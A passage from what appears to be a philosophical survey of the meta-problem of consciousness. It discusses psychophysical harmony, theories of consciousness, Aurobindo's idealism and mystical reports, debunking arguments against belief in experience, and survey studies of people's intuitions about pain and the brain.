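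Cutter and Crummett use the term "psychophysical harmony" for the close fit between experiences and behaviour, and among experiences themselves. It includes the match between people's experiences and their true reports about them. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, argues that the puzzle about pain and similar cases depends on three assumptions: that experiences are distinct from physical and functional states, that they give people reasons by their nature, and that the physical world is causally closed. If all three are true, the laws connecting brain and experience could have given everyone a constant lukewarm sensation, as if they were lying in a tepid pool, while they went on discussing paintings and praising the taste of oranges. Pautz adds that the puzzle remains even if those laws could not have been different, because they would still show a striking, unexplained pattern.

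Materialists who identify pain with a brain state avoid the puzzle in this form, because they do not have two things to match. But Pautz thinks they must also say that pain is bad only because of what it does, for instance because it makes people want it to stop. Cutter and Crummett find this implausible. They imagine a disembodied mind with exactly the same experience as someone being tortured. Its pain causes no behaviour but still seems bad. The intuition is strong, though a materialist who rejects zombies may also distrust imagined minds of this kind.

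Saad replies in *A Teleological Strategy for Solving the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2019) by proposing a basic law of nature that refers to reasons. Roughly, an experience causes whatever physical state would be the most appropriate response to it, within certain limits. Pain gives people a reason to withdraw their hands, so it makes them withdraw them. An experience of red gives people a reason to judge that they are having one, so it makes them judge this. The proposal covers reports of experience as well as responses to pain, but it requires a law unlike any in physics. Cutter and Crummett note that a correlationist could adopt a similar law in reverse, on which each brain state produces the experience that best justifies that state's effects. Harmony therefore gives interactionists no advantage over correlationists.

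Cutter and Crummett conclude that God probably chose the laws. They illustrate their reasoning with made-up numbers: if atheism starts out ten times as probable as theism, and harmony is fifty times as likely on theism as on atheism, then theism ends up five times as probable as atheism. It is hard to know how anyone could estimate the fifty, since there is no agreed way to count the laws that might have held. Pautz asks why we should not equally infer from the amount of suffering that God loves suffering. Cutter and Crummett answer that a God who knew what was valuable would have a reason to create it.

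Some physicists explain other fortunate features of our universe by supposing there are many universes with different laws, and that we can only find ourselves in one that permits life. Mørch observes that this doesn't work for harmony, because people who pursued pain could also be alive to notice it. She thinks harmony is better explained by her own view that if pain has any power, it can only be the power to make people try to avoid it. This is simpler than a law about reasons, if one shares her judgement about what is conceivable.

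### What a scientific theory should explain

Scientists who look for the basis of consciousness in the brain usually leave these metaphysical questions open. Chalmers proposes a test that still applies to their theories. A theory that identifies some mechanism as the basis of consciousness should also explain how that mechanism plays a central role in producing people's judgements about consciousness. It would be very strange if the mechanism that makes the woman's tooth hurt had little to do with her saying that it hurts. Chalmers calls this test the meta-problem challenge, and he suggested a similar one in 1990.

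Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has particular trouble explaining how experience could cause talk about itself. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information, which roughly means that its parts affect one another in ways that treating them separately would not capture. A quantity called phi measures this integration. The theory also implies that a simulation of any high-phi system could perform the same computations with a phi of zero. The simulation would say that it was conscious and be just as puzzled about it, so phi seems to play no essential part in explaining why anyone says these things. It is also unclear why a system with high phi should be more likely to say them than one with moderate phi.

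Defenders of the theory can use a reply from realizationism. A wooden ladder holds up a painter even though an aluminium one would work just as well. In the same way, high phi might cause the reports in systems that have it, although other systems could make the same reports without it. Chalmers thinks this reply may work for theories that tie consciousness to biology, but he finds it far from obvious how high phi would cause a report at all.

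*Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness* makes a related objection to a wider group of theories, including some on which a state is conscious because of a higher-order thought about it. These theories require conscious processes to involve a particular pattern of causes, but the processes could affect the rest of the organism in the same way without that pattern. The pattern is like a carving in the ladder's wood, which does not help hold the painter up.

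The objection also applies to global workspace theory, although that theory does better on Chalmers's test. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to systems such as memory, planning and speech. People can presumably report only what is available in this way, so the workspace is clearly connected to reports. A critic might say that someone can report a toothache as long as information about it reaches the speech system, however many other systems receive it. A defender can answer that a conversation with a dentist also draws on memory and planning, so wide availability does contribute to what the patient says.

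The theory does not yet explain why people find experience puzzling. The workspace also makes information about tomorrow's train times available, and nobody finds those times impossible to explain physically. Defenders could add an introspective model that represents some of the workspace's contents as simple and directly known. The model would then explain most of the puzzlement, and the workspace would supply the model with information.

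Chalmers also uses the test to suggest what to look for: a property that disposes sensory states to appear simple to introspection, and that these states can have even in creatures that never introspect. Such a property would help explain the intuitions, and he would consider it a strong candidate for the physical basis of consciousness.

*Two Caveats to the Meta-Problem Challenge* (2020) questions how much the test can show. The first caveat is that the mechanism that makes a content conscious may work the same way whatever that content is, in which case the two will have no systematic connection. A printing press works the same way whether it is printing a cookery book or a book about the mystery of consciousness, so studying the press will not explain the second book's contents. The second caveat is that people's intuitions about the hard problem deserve no special status when we try to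 solve it.

The first caveat defends global workspace theory well, since the theory needs to explain how reports are possible but perhaps not why they express puzzlement. It does less for integrated information theory. A mechanism can be necessary for reports without determining their content, but phi above zero isn't necessary for them, because the simulation with zero phi makes every report that the conscious system makes.

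## An idealist account from contemplative practice

Interactionists and panpsychists try to fit experience into the physical world. Idealists hold that the world is fundamentally mental and that physical facts depend on mental ones. They therefore have to explain why matter and experience seem so different, rather than how experience comes from matter.

### What idealists believe

The best-known idealist, George Berkeley, held that to exist is to be perceived, so a table consists of the way it appears to observers. Chalmers, in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, contrasts such views with "realist" idealism, on which the table exists whether or not anyone looks at it but is made of mental states. On realist idealism, as on Russellian panpsychism, physicists describe only how these states are related. He thinks views like Berkeley's have trouble explaining why experience is so orderly, unless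 God arranges it. A table looks slightly different from each side and much the same the next day, and the obvious explanation is that a single table causes all these experiences.

Realist idealists disagree about whose mental states make up the world. Some say they belong to particles, others to the universe as a whole. Bernardo Kastrup's *An Ontological Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* (2017) describes living things as "dissociated alters" of one universal consciousness, somewhat like the separate personalities in a dissociative disorder. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the main difficulty for idealism is explaining why a mental world is so lawful and why everyone finds the same one. Kastrup answers that the universal consciousness follows laws of its own. This leaves the laws unexplained, but physicalists also have to take some laws as basic.

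### Trained attention

Kvassay distinguishes idealist systems that rest on argument alone from those that include practices such as meditation, through which people try to experience what the system describes. He thinks practitioners' reports could help with the meta-problem, though he warns that each tradition describes its experiences in terms that suit its own philosophy.

In *The Mystic and the Metaphysician*, the philosopher Miri Albahari (2019) explains how meditation might provide evidence. People usually get lost in the content of their thoughts. Someone who remembers a quarrel, for example, is soon having it again in her head. Meditation trains her to notice the memory as something happening now, and some techniques then turn her attention from memories and sensations to the awareness in which they appear. Mystics report that this awareness does not belong to a separate self and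 that it underlies everything.

To show how this could happen, Albahari imagines a tank that removes a person's sights, sounds, bodily sensations, thoughts and memories one after another. She would then have no sense of being in a place, of time passing, or of being a subject who faces objects. Albahari finds it conceivable that awareness would remain. When the objects returned, the person would no longer think that her awareness was confined to one point of view, just as someone raised in a square, windowless room would stop thinking of space as square after seeing the open air. But one can equally imagine that awareness would disappear with the last of its objects.

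Albahari offers this as an account of spiritual awakening, but it also suggests an answer to the meta-problem. If people wrongly assume that awareness is divided into separate private centres, they will think that what appears to them is a world of objects outside the mind, and then wonder how such objects could produce a mind.

### Four layers and three intuitions

Sri Aurobindo (1872–1950) studied classics at Cambridge, joined the Indian independence movement, and based his philosophy partly on his own spiritual experiences. In *The Life Divine* he argued that the waking mind is only a small part of a person. Kvassay describes four further layers:

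- The subconscious stores impressions of the past and returns them as dreams, habits and unexplained impulses.
- The submental is a dim awareness belonging to the living body, which reacts to contact without the mind's help, as a simple animal might.
- The inner or "subliminal" self has the same abilities as the waking mind but in a stronger form. Aurobindo credits it with pain relief under hypnosis and with dreams that solve problems.
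- The superconscient is far above the waking mind. Few people reach it, though Aurobindo thinks that a weakened form of it appears in genius.

Waking awareness is a shifting mixture of what reaches it from these layers, and Kvassay uses this to explain three kinds of intuition. The first is the impression that matter and consciousness are opposites. Only the superconscient can perceive their unity, so the impression persists even in people whose philosophy denies it. The second is that consciousness seems worthier than matter. Matter looks inert, whereas consciousness seems to be our essence and what lets us shape matter. The third is that our present condition seems incomplete. This dissatisfaction usually reaches us through the inner self and leads some people to spiritual practice and others to science or improving the world.

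Only the first of these does much to create the hard problem. The second resembles the peripheral intuition that experience gives life its value, and a person could have the third without wondering how pain could be physical.

Aurobindo's explanation of the first is also incomplete. Like Armstrong, he has to explain why failing to see that mind and matter are one should make them seem opposed. He can add that the mind tends to think in opposites, and he gives pleasure and pain or good and evil as further examples. But people also think of hot and cold as opposites, and they readily accept a single physical explanation of both.

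### Keeping one intuition and rejecting another

Aurobindo also used the apparent gap to argue against materialism. *The Playful Self-Involution of Divine Consciousness* (Medhananda, 2022) discusses passages in which Aurobindo says that no inference can cross the "gulf" between the brain and consciousness, and that consciousness could not have emerged from wholly unconscious matter. He concludes that matter only appears to be unconscious.

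He therefore accepts the intuition that unconscious matter could not explain experience, but rejects the intuition that matter and experience are different in kind. These positions are consistent, because the first does not imply that the matter around us is actually unconscious.

But a non-reductive account that corrects one intuition in this way needs to justify the intuitions it keeps. If thinking in opposites misleads people about what matter is, it might also mislead them about what unconscious matter could produce. Aurobindo made a similar criticism of the followers of Śaṅkara, who taught over a thousand years ago that only an impersonal absolute is real and that the world is ultimately an illusion. *Cutting the Knot of the World Problem* (2021) recounts that he accused them of turning "our mental difficulty in understanding" how the absolute could become the world into a proof that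 it could not. A materialist can likewise object that Aurobindo treats the difficulty of understanding how unconscious matter could produce consciousness as proof that it could not.

Aurobindo also has to explain how a single consciousness could become unaware of its own unity. He says it limits itself to many points of view, each of which becomes absorbed in its own concerns. Medhananda compares this to being so absorbed in a televised football match that one does not notice the dog asleep on the couch. The comparison clarifies the idea, but a person can look at the dog at will, whereas Aurobindo thinks perceiving the unity of mind and matter requires a transformation of the mind.

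Like reductive accounts based on introspective opacity, Aurobindo's account traces the apparent gap to something introspection misses, but in his case this is the unity of mind and matter rather than the brain's mechanisms. His explanation refers to consciousness at every step, so it is not the topic-neutral explanation Chalmers asks for. An idealist who wants to account for why people *say* there is a gap still needs to explain the mechanism that produces those words.

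### Hidden layers and subliminal learning

Kvassay thinks functional architectures could supply the mechanism. He suggests that each layer of Sloman and Chrisley's robot design could have its own kind of consciousness. If termites, which only react to their surroundings, have rudimentary awareness, that awareness might persist below the surface in animals that later evolved the ability to deliberate and reflect. This would correspond to Aurobindo's submental layer. The match is only partial, because the robot design has nothing like the superconscient, the one layer that can perceive the unity of mind and matter.

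Kvassay cites an experiment in *Prevailing theories of consciousness are challenged by novel cross-modal associations* (Scott, Samaha and colleagues, 2018) as possible evidence for hidden layers. According to global workspace theory, the brain can combine information from different senses only if the person is conscious of at least some of it. The researchers tested whether people could learn to associate a sound with a sight without being aware of either.

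For each of 60 volunteers, the researchers found a volume at which the person could no longer make out spoken words, and a display time at which the person felt they were only guessing at written ones. The researchers then presented two pairs of words at these settings, such as the spoken name "Mike" with the written word "pianist", and "Paul" with "banker". Immediately after, the volunteer clearly heard one of the names, saw one of the professions, and pressed a key to show whether the profession was creative.

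Volunteers were slower when the name and the profession had been paired (d = 0.33, p = .013). The researchers suggest that hearing the name prepared the response for its profession, and that the brain suppressed this response during the delay and then had to overcome the suppression. Whatever caused the slowing, the earlier pairing could affect people's speed only if they had learned it.

Two experiments that used only spoken or only written words gave similar results (d = 0.37 and 0.36). Another experiment, with tones and rows of symbols, gave weaker evidence, with a Bayes factor of 2.05. The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real effect than no effect, and the researchers treat values above about 3 as substantial evidence. *Unconscious multisensory integration* reports related findings for touch and vision from a small sample.

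Kvassay proposes that a submental layer was conscious of the words although the volunteers were not aware of it. But the results do not require any hidden experience, because the brain may have linked the words unconsciously. Scott and colleagues point out that higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it, allow such links. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* considers the weaker hypothesis that consciousness makes learning across the senses easier without being necessary for it. Alternatively, the volunteers may have experienced the words too faintly to report them, since the threshold depended on their own judgement.

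Reaction times cannot show which of these is right, because a layer of experience that nobody can report would produce the same key presses as no experience. Even if the submental layer exists, Kvassay does not trace any of his three intuitions specifically to it.

### Whether the traditions agree

Contemplative reports would be stronger evidence if people from unconnected traditions discovered the same thing. Albahari quotes the Christian mystic Meister Eckhart on being one with God, a Sufi text on being one with Allah, and Hindu sources on being one with Brahman. She argues that they differ only in the name they use. Each seems to describe an awareness without sensation, thought, space, time or any division between self and world, and two such experiences would contain nothing that could differ. The philosopher Steven Katz argued in 1978 that there are no such experiences, because culture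 shapes what mystics experience as well as how they describe it.

Albahari selected reports that fit a definition of mystical experience as contact with an underlying unity, so some of the agreement among them comes from the selection. Early Buddhism is harder to fit into this account because scholars usually read the Buddha as teaching that consciousness is impermanent and arises only with its objects. Albahari takes the passages behind that reading as practical advice for loosening people's attachment to a self, and cites others that seem to describe a limitless consciousness.

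People who have had similar experiences may still disagree about what those experiences show about matter. In January 1908, after three days of instruction from a yogi, Aurobindo experienced the world as a play of empty forms, like images on a cinema screen. Later, during a year in jail, he saw the god Krishna in the bars of his cell, his blankets and the other prisoners, and he came to regard the world as fully real and divine. He thought the second experience completed the first. A follower of Śaṅkara could reply that the first was higher and that Aurobindo had fallen back from it.

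The dispute continues among idealists today. Albahari's *Is Universal Consciousness Fit for Ground?* develops a "Perennial Idealism" from the mystics' claims. *Can Consciousness Have Blind Spots?* (2024) defends Aurobindo against her view, which it traces to Śaṅkara. More meditation may not settle the dispute, since each side can treat the other's experience as an earlier or lower stage.

### Whether training teaches people what to find

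Aurobindo's two experiences closely match two stages that the Bengali saint Ramakrishna had described, and *Cutting the Knot of the World Problem* says that Ramakrishna's teachings had strongly influenced him. He may therefore have experienced what he had learned to expect. But he reported that the first experience came unasked, when he was hoping for the spiritual power to act in the world, not a vision of its unreality. Expectation better explains how he later fitted the two experiences together than why the first one occurred.

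Palitsky (2023) observes that Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation can interpret difficult experiences through several frameworks, and that these frameworks also guide what people do next. Two meditators who have lost their usual sense of self might therefore draw opposite conclusions about the brain, depending on whether they consult a neuroscientist or a monk.

Albahari answers the charge of bias by suggesting that trained meditators may be better observers than other people, citing evidence that mindfulness makes people more alert and less swayed by emotion. She also cites brain scans showing that activity in the posterior cingulate cortex falls when meditators report undistracted awareness, and that a similar fall in people taking psychedelics goes with higher ratings of "ego dissolution". These findings suggest that people's experience does change in roughly the way they say.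 But the change could equally come from the brain suspending its model of a self, and one of the papers she cites describes the self as the illusory content of such a model.

There is also little research on losing the sense of self, and it suggests that the loss takes several forms. Albahari replies that most of the people studied may be at different points on the way to the same final state. She may be right, but the same reply could be given to almost any pattern of results.

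She accepts that meditation cannot show that consciousness is fundamental. It can show at most that people of any culture can have an experience in which consciousness *appears* to be fundamental, and this might still be a hallucination. To argue that it is not a hallucination, she points out that materialists have not solved the hard problem, so they cannot assume that the brain explains what mystics report. But reductionists think they can explain why materialism seems to leave experience out, and if they are right, the fact that it seems to is not good evidence for idealism.

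### Replacing each intuition with a function

Kvassay acknowledges that materialists could find a useful function for each of his three intuitions. Creatures have to tell pleasant things from painful ones to survive, and Aurobindo himself called pain a "device of Nature". Valuing consciousness might strengthen the instinct for self-preservation, much as Humphrey proposed. Dissatisfaction might keep people from settling into a way of life that later becomes a liability. Kvassay does not decide between these explanations and Aurobindo's.

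The replacement for the first intuition is the weakest, because the need to distinguish pleasure from pain does not explain why mind and matter seem opposed. A materialist would do better to say that an introspective model represents experience as simple and unlike anything physical.

Aurobindo's account has the testable consequence that people who reach the highest states should stop feeling that mind and matter are opposed, whereas studying philosophy should not have this effect. But a reductionist could explain this too, since long training might change the introspective model, and long-term practitioners have usually studied texts that tell them to expect unity. The evidence for his account would be stronger if meditators lost the intuition after learning only the technique, from teachers who had told them nothing about what they would find.

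## Whether explaining the intuitions discredits them

Suppose researchers trace the whole process that leads the woman with the toothache to say that her pain cannot be physical. They find an introspective model and ordinary neurons, but no sign of irreducible experience. An illusionist would say that she no longer has any reason to believe what she says. Whether that follows depends on how her experience is related to this process.

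### The debunking argument

Debunking arguments try to show that a whole class of beliefs is unjustified because people hold them for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. Suppose a man believes it is raining in Lima because he read it in a fortune cookie. He may be right, but his belief is unjustified, since he would have read the same thing during a drought. Some atheists argue that people believe in gods for reasons that have nothing to do with any gods, such as a tendency to assume that someone causes storms. In 2006 the philosopher Richard Joyce argued that people have moral beliefs because of evolutionary pressures, and that these beliefs are therefore unjustified. Ancestors who felt obliged to look after their children would have left more descendants whether or not there were any objective moral truths.

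Chalmers sets out a version about consciousness, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they have such an explanation, they are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

A successful topic-neutral explanation would seem to establish the first premise. The argument for the second is that if consciousness has nothing to do with why we believe in it, we could be right only by luck.

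The conclusion is weaker than illusionism, because an unjustified belief can still be true. But someone who accepted the conclusion would have little reason to keep believing in experience, and Chalmers regards illusionism as the natural next step.

A narrower version of the argument attacks only the belief that experience is irreducible. It is similar to Sharon Street's argument that if moral truths were objective, evolution would have left us with unreliable moral beliefs. One can respond to Street by keeping the moral beliefs and giving up the claim that moral truths are objective. Type-B materialists could likewise accept that the woman's tooth hurts and use the explanation to discredit only her belief that the pain is non-physical.

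### Explanations that leave out the table

Chalmers points out that "independent" can mean several things. An explanation might be independent of consciousness only in that it does not mention consciousness. A physicist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing particles, light and nerve cells, without using the word "table". This would not discredit the belief, because some of those particles make up the table.

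An explanation might also be independent in the sense that everything it mentions could exist without consciousness. A neuroscientist could explain the belief about the table by activity in the visual system, and a hallucination might produce the same activity in an empty room. The belief is still justified if a table in fact caused the activity.

The second premise is therefore plausible only if experience neither causes any part of the process nor is connected to it as closely as a table is to its particles. A topic-neutral explanation alone does not show that experience meets these conditions.

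The comparison is most useful to materialists who identify pain with a brain process. On their view, the researchers may have been describing the woman's pain without calling it pain. Non-reductionists do not think that neurons make up a pain as particles make up a table, so they have to connect the pain to the process in some other way.

### Three replies and their costs

Chalmers thinks non-reductionists can block the debunking argument in any of three ways. One is to distinguish beliefs from intuitions. A topic-neutral explanation accounts for the woman's disposition to judge and say certain things. But Chalmers holds that her belief about her pain includes the pain. If so, an explanation that leaves out the pain doesn't fully explain the belief.

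This reply depends on a disputed account of belief. It also defends the belief "it feels like this" better than the belief "no brain scan could capture this". The second belief adds a claim about brain scans, and having the pain as part of the thought does not support that claim.

Another reply is that a belief can be justified without being caused by what it is about. People know that seven is a prime number, although the number has presumably never caused anyone to believe this. In his 1996 book, Chalmers wrote of beliefs about experience that "it is having the experiences that justifies the beliefs". If acquaintance with her pain justifies the woman's belief, it doesn't matter that the belief has a separate causal explanation, as long as the process that causes the belief doesn't disturb the acquaintance.

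Defenders of this reply have to say how strong the justification is. Pautz imagines a world where people are acquainted with the redness of the tomatoes themselves. If these people heard strong but misleading arguments that colour is an illusion, they ought to become less confident that the tomatoes are red. So acquaintance doesn't seem to protect a belief from every argument against it. One could say instead that all truths about a person's experience are automatically part of her evidence, but then she would be entitled to be certain of the exact ratio between the loudness of two sounds. Pautz suspects we may have to accept our certainty that we are conscious as an unexplained fact, or else give it up. Without that certainty, Pautz would still reject illusionism, but would have to do so by weighing reasons on both sides.

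The remaining reply is that experience carries out the processes that produce the intuitions. If it does, the woman's pain helps cause her belief about it, much as a table helps cause beliefs about tables. This is the most direct answer to the debunking argument. It is also the hardest to defend, because it requires a causal role for experience that neither interactionists nor panpsychists have worked out in detail, and correlationists can't use it.

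### The coincidence argument

Chalmers admits that the replies leave some discomfort, and turns it into a second argument:

1. Our intuitions about consciousness have an explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, and if the intuitions are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
3. It is not a coincidence that they are correct.
4. So they are not correct.

The argument is about intuitions, which are only dispositions to judge and report, so saying that beliefs contain experiences doesn't help. Appealing to acquaintance doesn't help either, because the woman may be fully entitled to believe that she is in pain, and it could still be an extraordinary coincidence that she says so.

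Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, had already made this point against Chalmers in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008). When a philosopher types a sentence about zombies, inner speech about consciousness leads to commands from the motor cortex, which contract the muscles that move the fingers. The philosopher's zombie twin has the same inner speech, with the same causes. So if experience has no physical effects, a purely physical part of Chalmers writes all his papers and would write them even if he were not conscious. Yudkowsky calls this part the "outer Chalmers" and considers it deranged because it has no valid reason for what it writes, yet on Chalmers's view its papers are right, "by a separate and additional miracle".

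Yudkowsky also discusses Chalmers's claim that having an experience justifies beliefs about it. Chalmers says the question is whether *he* is justified, not whether his brain is, and that if dualism is true, there is more to him than his brain. Yudkowsky answers that Chalmers wrote this down in a physical book, as his zombie twin did, so whatever justifies the inner Chalmers cannot explain the book. Even if a merely physical system has no beliefs and therefore can't be deranged, the sentences in the book would still be true, apparently by coincidence.

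Yudkowsky thinks this makes the theory needlessly complicated, because it requires non-physical properties, a separate physical reason why philosophers talk about them, and laws that happen to make the talk correct. Reductionism, which he prefers, needs only one explanation for both the experience and the talk, and so does a dualism in which the mind can move the body.

The objection is a good one against correlationism, but Yudkowsky applies it to anyone who thinks zombies are possible. A reader commenting on the essay *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023) agrees with its criticism of this step but calls the error subtle, because many philosophers think that the possibility of zombies, together with plausible further assumptions, does imply that experience has no effects. Russellian panpsychists are a counterexample, because they can say that pain helps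 cause the woman's complaint and that something without experience would play the same causal role in a zombie world.

Finding the mechanism behind people's reports of experience does not remove the apparent coincidence that those reports match real experience. *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers the suggestion that a zombie would describe red just as we do because its brain encodes red as a primitive. This helps people who think experience has no effects, since it shows how the reports could arise without experience causing them. But the post still calls the match a "baffling coincidence".

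### How much luck remains

Correlationists can appeal to laws of nature to explain the match, and realizationists can say that experience causes the reports. Chalmers thinks some luck remains on either view.

He is not sure how serious this is. Beliefs about tables could also occur without tables, yet we don't call it a coincidence that they are usually true. Perhaps every belief that depends on laws of nature involves some luck of this sort. The case of experience still troubles him more because he worries that experience may be an optional extra.

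Chalmers returned to the subject in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020), one of three replies he wrote to commentaries on his original article.

Pautz, one of the commentators, argues that even if the computations could have occurred without experience, the match need not be a coincidence. Suppose that experiences are certain carbon-based brain states. Silicon creatures might have evolved instead, with the same computations and reports but none of those states. The computations would then have occurred without experience. But on this view the difference is unimportant, because the silicon creatures would have other states that served them equally well, and they would be right about those. Our being made of carbon doesn't need the kind of explanation that a monkey typing a line of Shakespeare would.

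Pautz holds that there is a real coincidence only if three assumptions hold, the same three that the puzzle about why pain goes with avoidance requires. One of them is that experiences are distinct from physical states, so the coincidence argument is a problem for correlationists but much less of one for materialists who identify experience with a brain state.

Pautz doubts that illusionists can avoid explaining the match between experience and behavior by denying that experience exists. If the *illusion* of pain by its nature gives people a reason to avoid it, illusionists still have to explain why people do avoid it. An illusionist can answer that the illusion doesn't by its nature give such a reason, and that people have reason to avoid a state because they want it to stop.

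### Evidence that both sides can explain

Both arguments depend on the assumption that explaining the intuitions without appealing to experience would help us determine whether experience is real. White argues that it would help very little, because each main position can explain the reports in its own way. If an alien or a future AI said that consciousness is hard to explain, we would have no obvious way to tell which kind of process had produced the remark without first taking a position on the hard problem. White suspects that the same is true of our own remarks.

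White thinks Chalmers makes this mistake when he sets aside weak illusionism because it leaves the hard problem unsolved. Weak illusionism could still correctly explain what people say. Chalmers can rule it out for that reason only if he assumes that the correct explanation of what people say will also solve the hard problem, which is what he hoped to find out.

A small calculation shows how this bears on debunking. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let A be the hypothesis that irreducible experience exists and B the hypothesis that it doesn't. When someone reports that her pain seems irreducible, the odds change by this rule:

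new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the report if A is true ÷ probability of the report if B is true)

Suppose the odds of A against B start at 1 to 2. If the report has a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 2. If its probability is 0.9 under A but only 0.3 under B, the ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 3 to 2.

Before anyone had suggested a mechanism, it might have been reasonable to think that a wholly physical creature was unlikely to insist that its pain was non-physical. The reports would then have supported A. A good topic-neutral explanation raises the probability that such a creature would make these reports from 0.3 to 0.9, which removes the support. So explaining the intuitions can take away a reason for believing in irreducible experience, but it doesn't provide a reason against it, since the odds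 only return to where they were before anyone considered the reports. To argue against irreducible experience, debunkers need another premise, for example that a theory without it is simpler.

White also argues that realists have other evidence in what they find when they reflect on their own experience and in the lack of any widely accepted physical account of it. The lack of an account is weak evidence at this stage, because reductionists also expect the science to take a long time.

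The force of the evidence from reflection depends on how one describes it. If the woman's evidence is that her tooth hurts, in the sense that strong illusionists deny, strong illusionism gives that evidence a probability of zero, and a single toothache refutes the view. If her evidence is only that she judges her tooth to hurt, both sides explain it equally well. Frankish admits that the intuition is powerful, but thinks the rational policy for now is not to trust it and to see how far illusionist research can get. A realist who believes she is acquainted with her pain has no reason to adopt that policy. Calculating probabilities cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the evidence is.

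White is therefore right that the existence of the reports cannot decide between the broad positions. More detailed evidence might still decide between particular theories, if one theory makes that evidence more probable than another does. The evidence could concern who has the intuitions, which mental states they are about, or whether a machine with a certain design would come to share them. Preferably, each side would have made its predictions in advance. For example, if people's intuitions varied with their skill at inferring other people's mental states, this would favour Bloom's theory over one based on the format of sensory signals.

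A correlationist can adopt any mechanism that an illusionist discovers and add that experience accompanies it. The two views will then always predict the same probabilities for what people say, so no experiment on reports can distinguish them. Interactionism is more open to refutation by experiment, at least if it predicts departures from the standard physical probabilities.

### What sort of evidence an intuition is

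In *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Sękowski and Rorot (2021) object that philosophers use the word "intuition" for several kinds of mental state, which differ in how much support they can give a claim. Sękowski and Rorot lean different ways, one towards realism about experience and the other towards illusionism, but they agree that Chalmers's use of the word prejudges the dispute.

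Some philosophers think intuitions are just opinions, with no more authority than any other belief. Sękowski and Rorot argue that on this view we should either stop giving intuitions about experience special attention or become illusionists. But an opinion with no special authority can still be true and well supported. Chalmers also wants to know what causes the intuitions, and we can investigate that without giving them any authority.

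Other philosophers reserve the word "intuition" for judgements that a person makes just by understanding a concept, as anyone who understands "bachelor" can judge that no bachelor is married. Such judgements are good evidence about the concept, but may be poor evidence about what the world contains. Sękowski and Rorot think this reading excludes realism, because people need language and other mental processes to form concepts, so experience can't be the main cause of the judgements. This argument is unconvincing, because many processes also come between a table and the belief that there is a table, and the table is still a cause of the belief.

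On a third reading, an intuition is a state in which something *seems* true, whether or not the person believes it. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, still seem unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Some philosophers think such states support a belief much as perception does. They often add that these states have a distinctive feel, and Sękowski and Rorot conclude that anyone who appeals to such states has already assumed that experience exists. An illusionist can avoid this conclusion by saying, as Frankish does, that when something seems true, the mind is only representing it as true, and no feel is involved.

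The choice of reading therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but Sękowski and Rorot are right that it affects how much an intuition can support. "My tooth hurts" reports a present state, "pain cannot be physical" is a theory about that state, and "there could be a zombie with my toothache" may express only how the speaker's concepts fit together. An explanation that discredits one of these judgements may not discredit the others. If the woman learned that she calls pain non-physical only because her introspective model leaves out the neurons, she would have good reason to doubt the theory, but not to doubt that her tooth hurts.

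## How widespread the intuitions are

People who argue about what the intuitions can support usually assume that most people have them. Psychologists and philosophers have begun to check this, and their findings are relevant to where the intuitions come from. If every human brain builds an introspective model that represents pain as simple and non-physical, people should tend to find pain puzzling wherever they grew up. If the intuitions come from a particular culture, such as one that teaches that people have immaterial souls, they should be common there and rare elsewhere. If people know by acquaintance that experience is irreducible, everyone who feels pain has the evidence, and those who attend most closely to their experience should be the most likely to notice this.

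If the intuitions were found everywhere, that would not show whether they come from an innate mechanism or from direct knowledge of experience, since everyone with a human brain presumably also has experience. Both explanations would have trouble accounting for intuitions found only in some places.

### Pain compared with water

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz tested explanatory and metaphysical intuitions, the two kinds that Chalmers considers central. In the first of four studies, 58 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk read that every pain involves activity in a brain region called the dorsal posterior insula. They read that activity towards the back of this region makes the pain throb and activity towards the front makes it stab. They also read a matching text about water, which explained that every sample consists of H2O and that the type of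 oxygen atom slightly affects the freezing point.

Participants then rated two claims about pain from 1 to 6: that neural activity in this region fully explains the properties of pain, and that the feeling of pain "is just" this activity. They rated the same claims about water and H2O. For pain, 81 per cent agreed with the claim about explanation and 79 per cent with the claim about identity. The average ratings for pain and water did not differ reliably.

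To test whether reading the text had led people to agree, Díaz ran a second study with 64 participants. One group read the whole text, another read only the paragraph about the correlation, and a third read no text. The groups' answers did not detectably differ, though each group had only about 21 people. Participants agreed more readily about water than about pain this time, but 81 and 77 per cent still accepted the two claims about pain.

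For the third study, Díaz rewrote the text to encourage the intuitions. The new version described pain as subjective and brain activity as objective, mentioned centuries of debate, and said it was still controversial whether the two are the same thing or merely correlated. Of 60 new participants, 57 per cent agreed that pain is just neural activity and 47 per cent that neural activity fully explains it. Of the 26 who rejected the first claim, 15 wrote something like "pain is more than just neural activity" and 15 complained about the state of the science, with four counted in both groups. The coders often disagreed about how to sort the answers, so these counts are rough.

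The fourth study, with 119 participants, tested what predicts the intuitions. Díaz combined four ratings into a single score for how far each person thought that pain and brain activity are separate. People who thought better of the science in the text had lower scores. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a score about 0.35 standard deviations lower for the quality of the science, and 0.18 lower for its completeness. Neither a test of reflection nor a measure of "inward thinking" reliably predicted the score. Díaz concludes that the intuitions are not widespread, and that people who have them are reacting to the state of the science rather than to anything about consciousness.

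### What people were agreeing to

The fourth study itself gives some reason to doubt that the intuitions are rare. On the combined score, 41 per cent of participants scored in favour of a gap, 48 per cent scored against it, and the rest were exactly in the middle.

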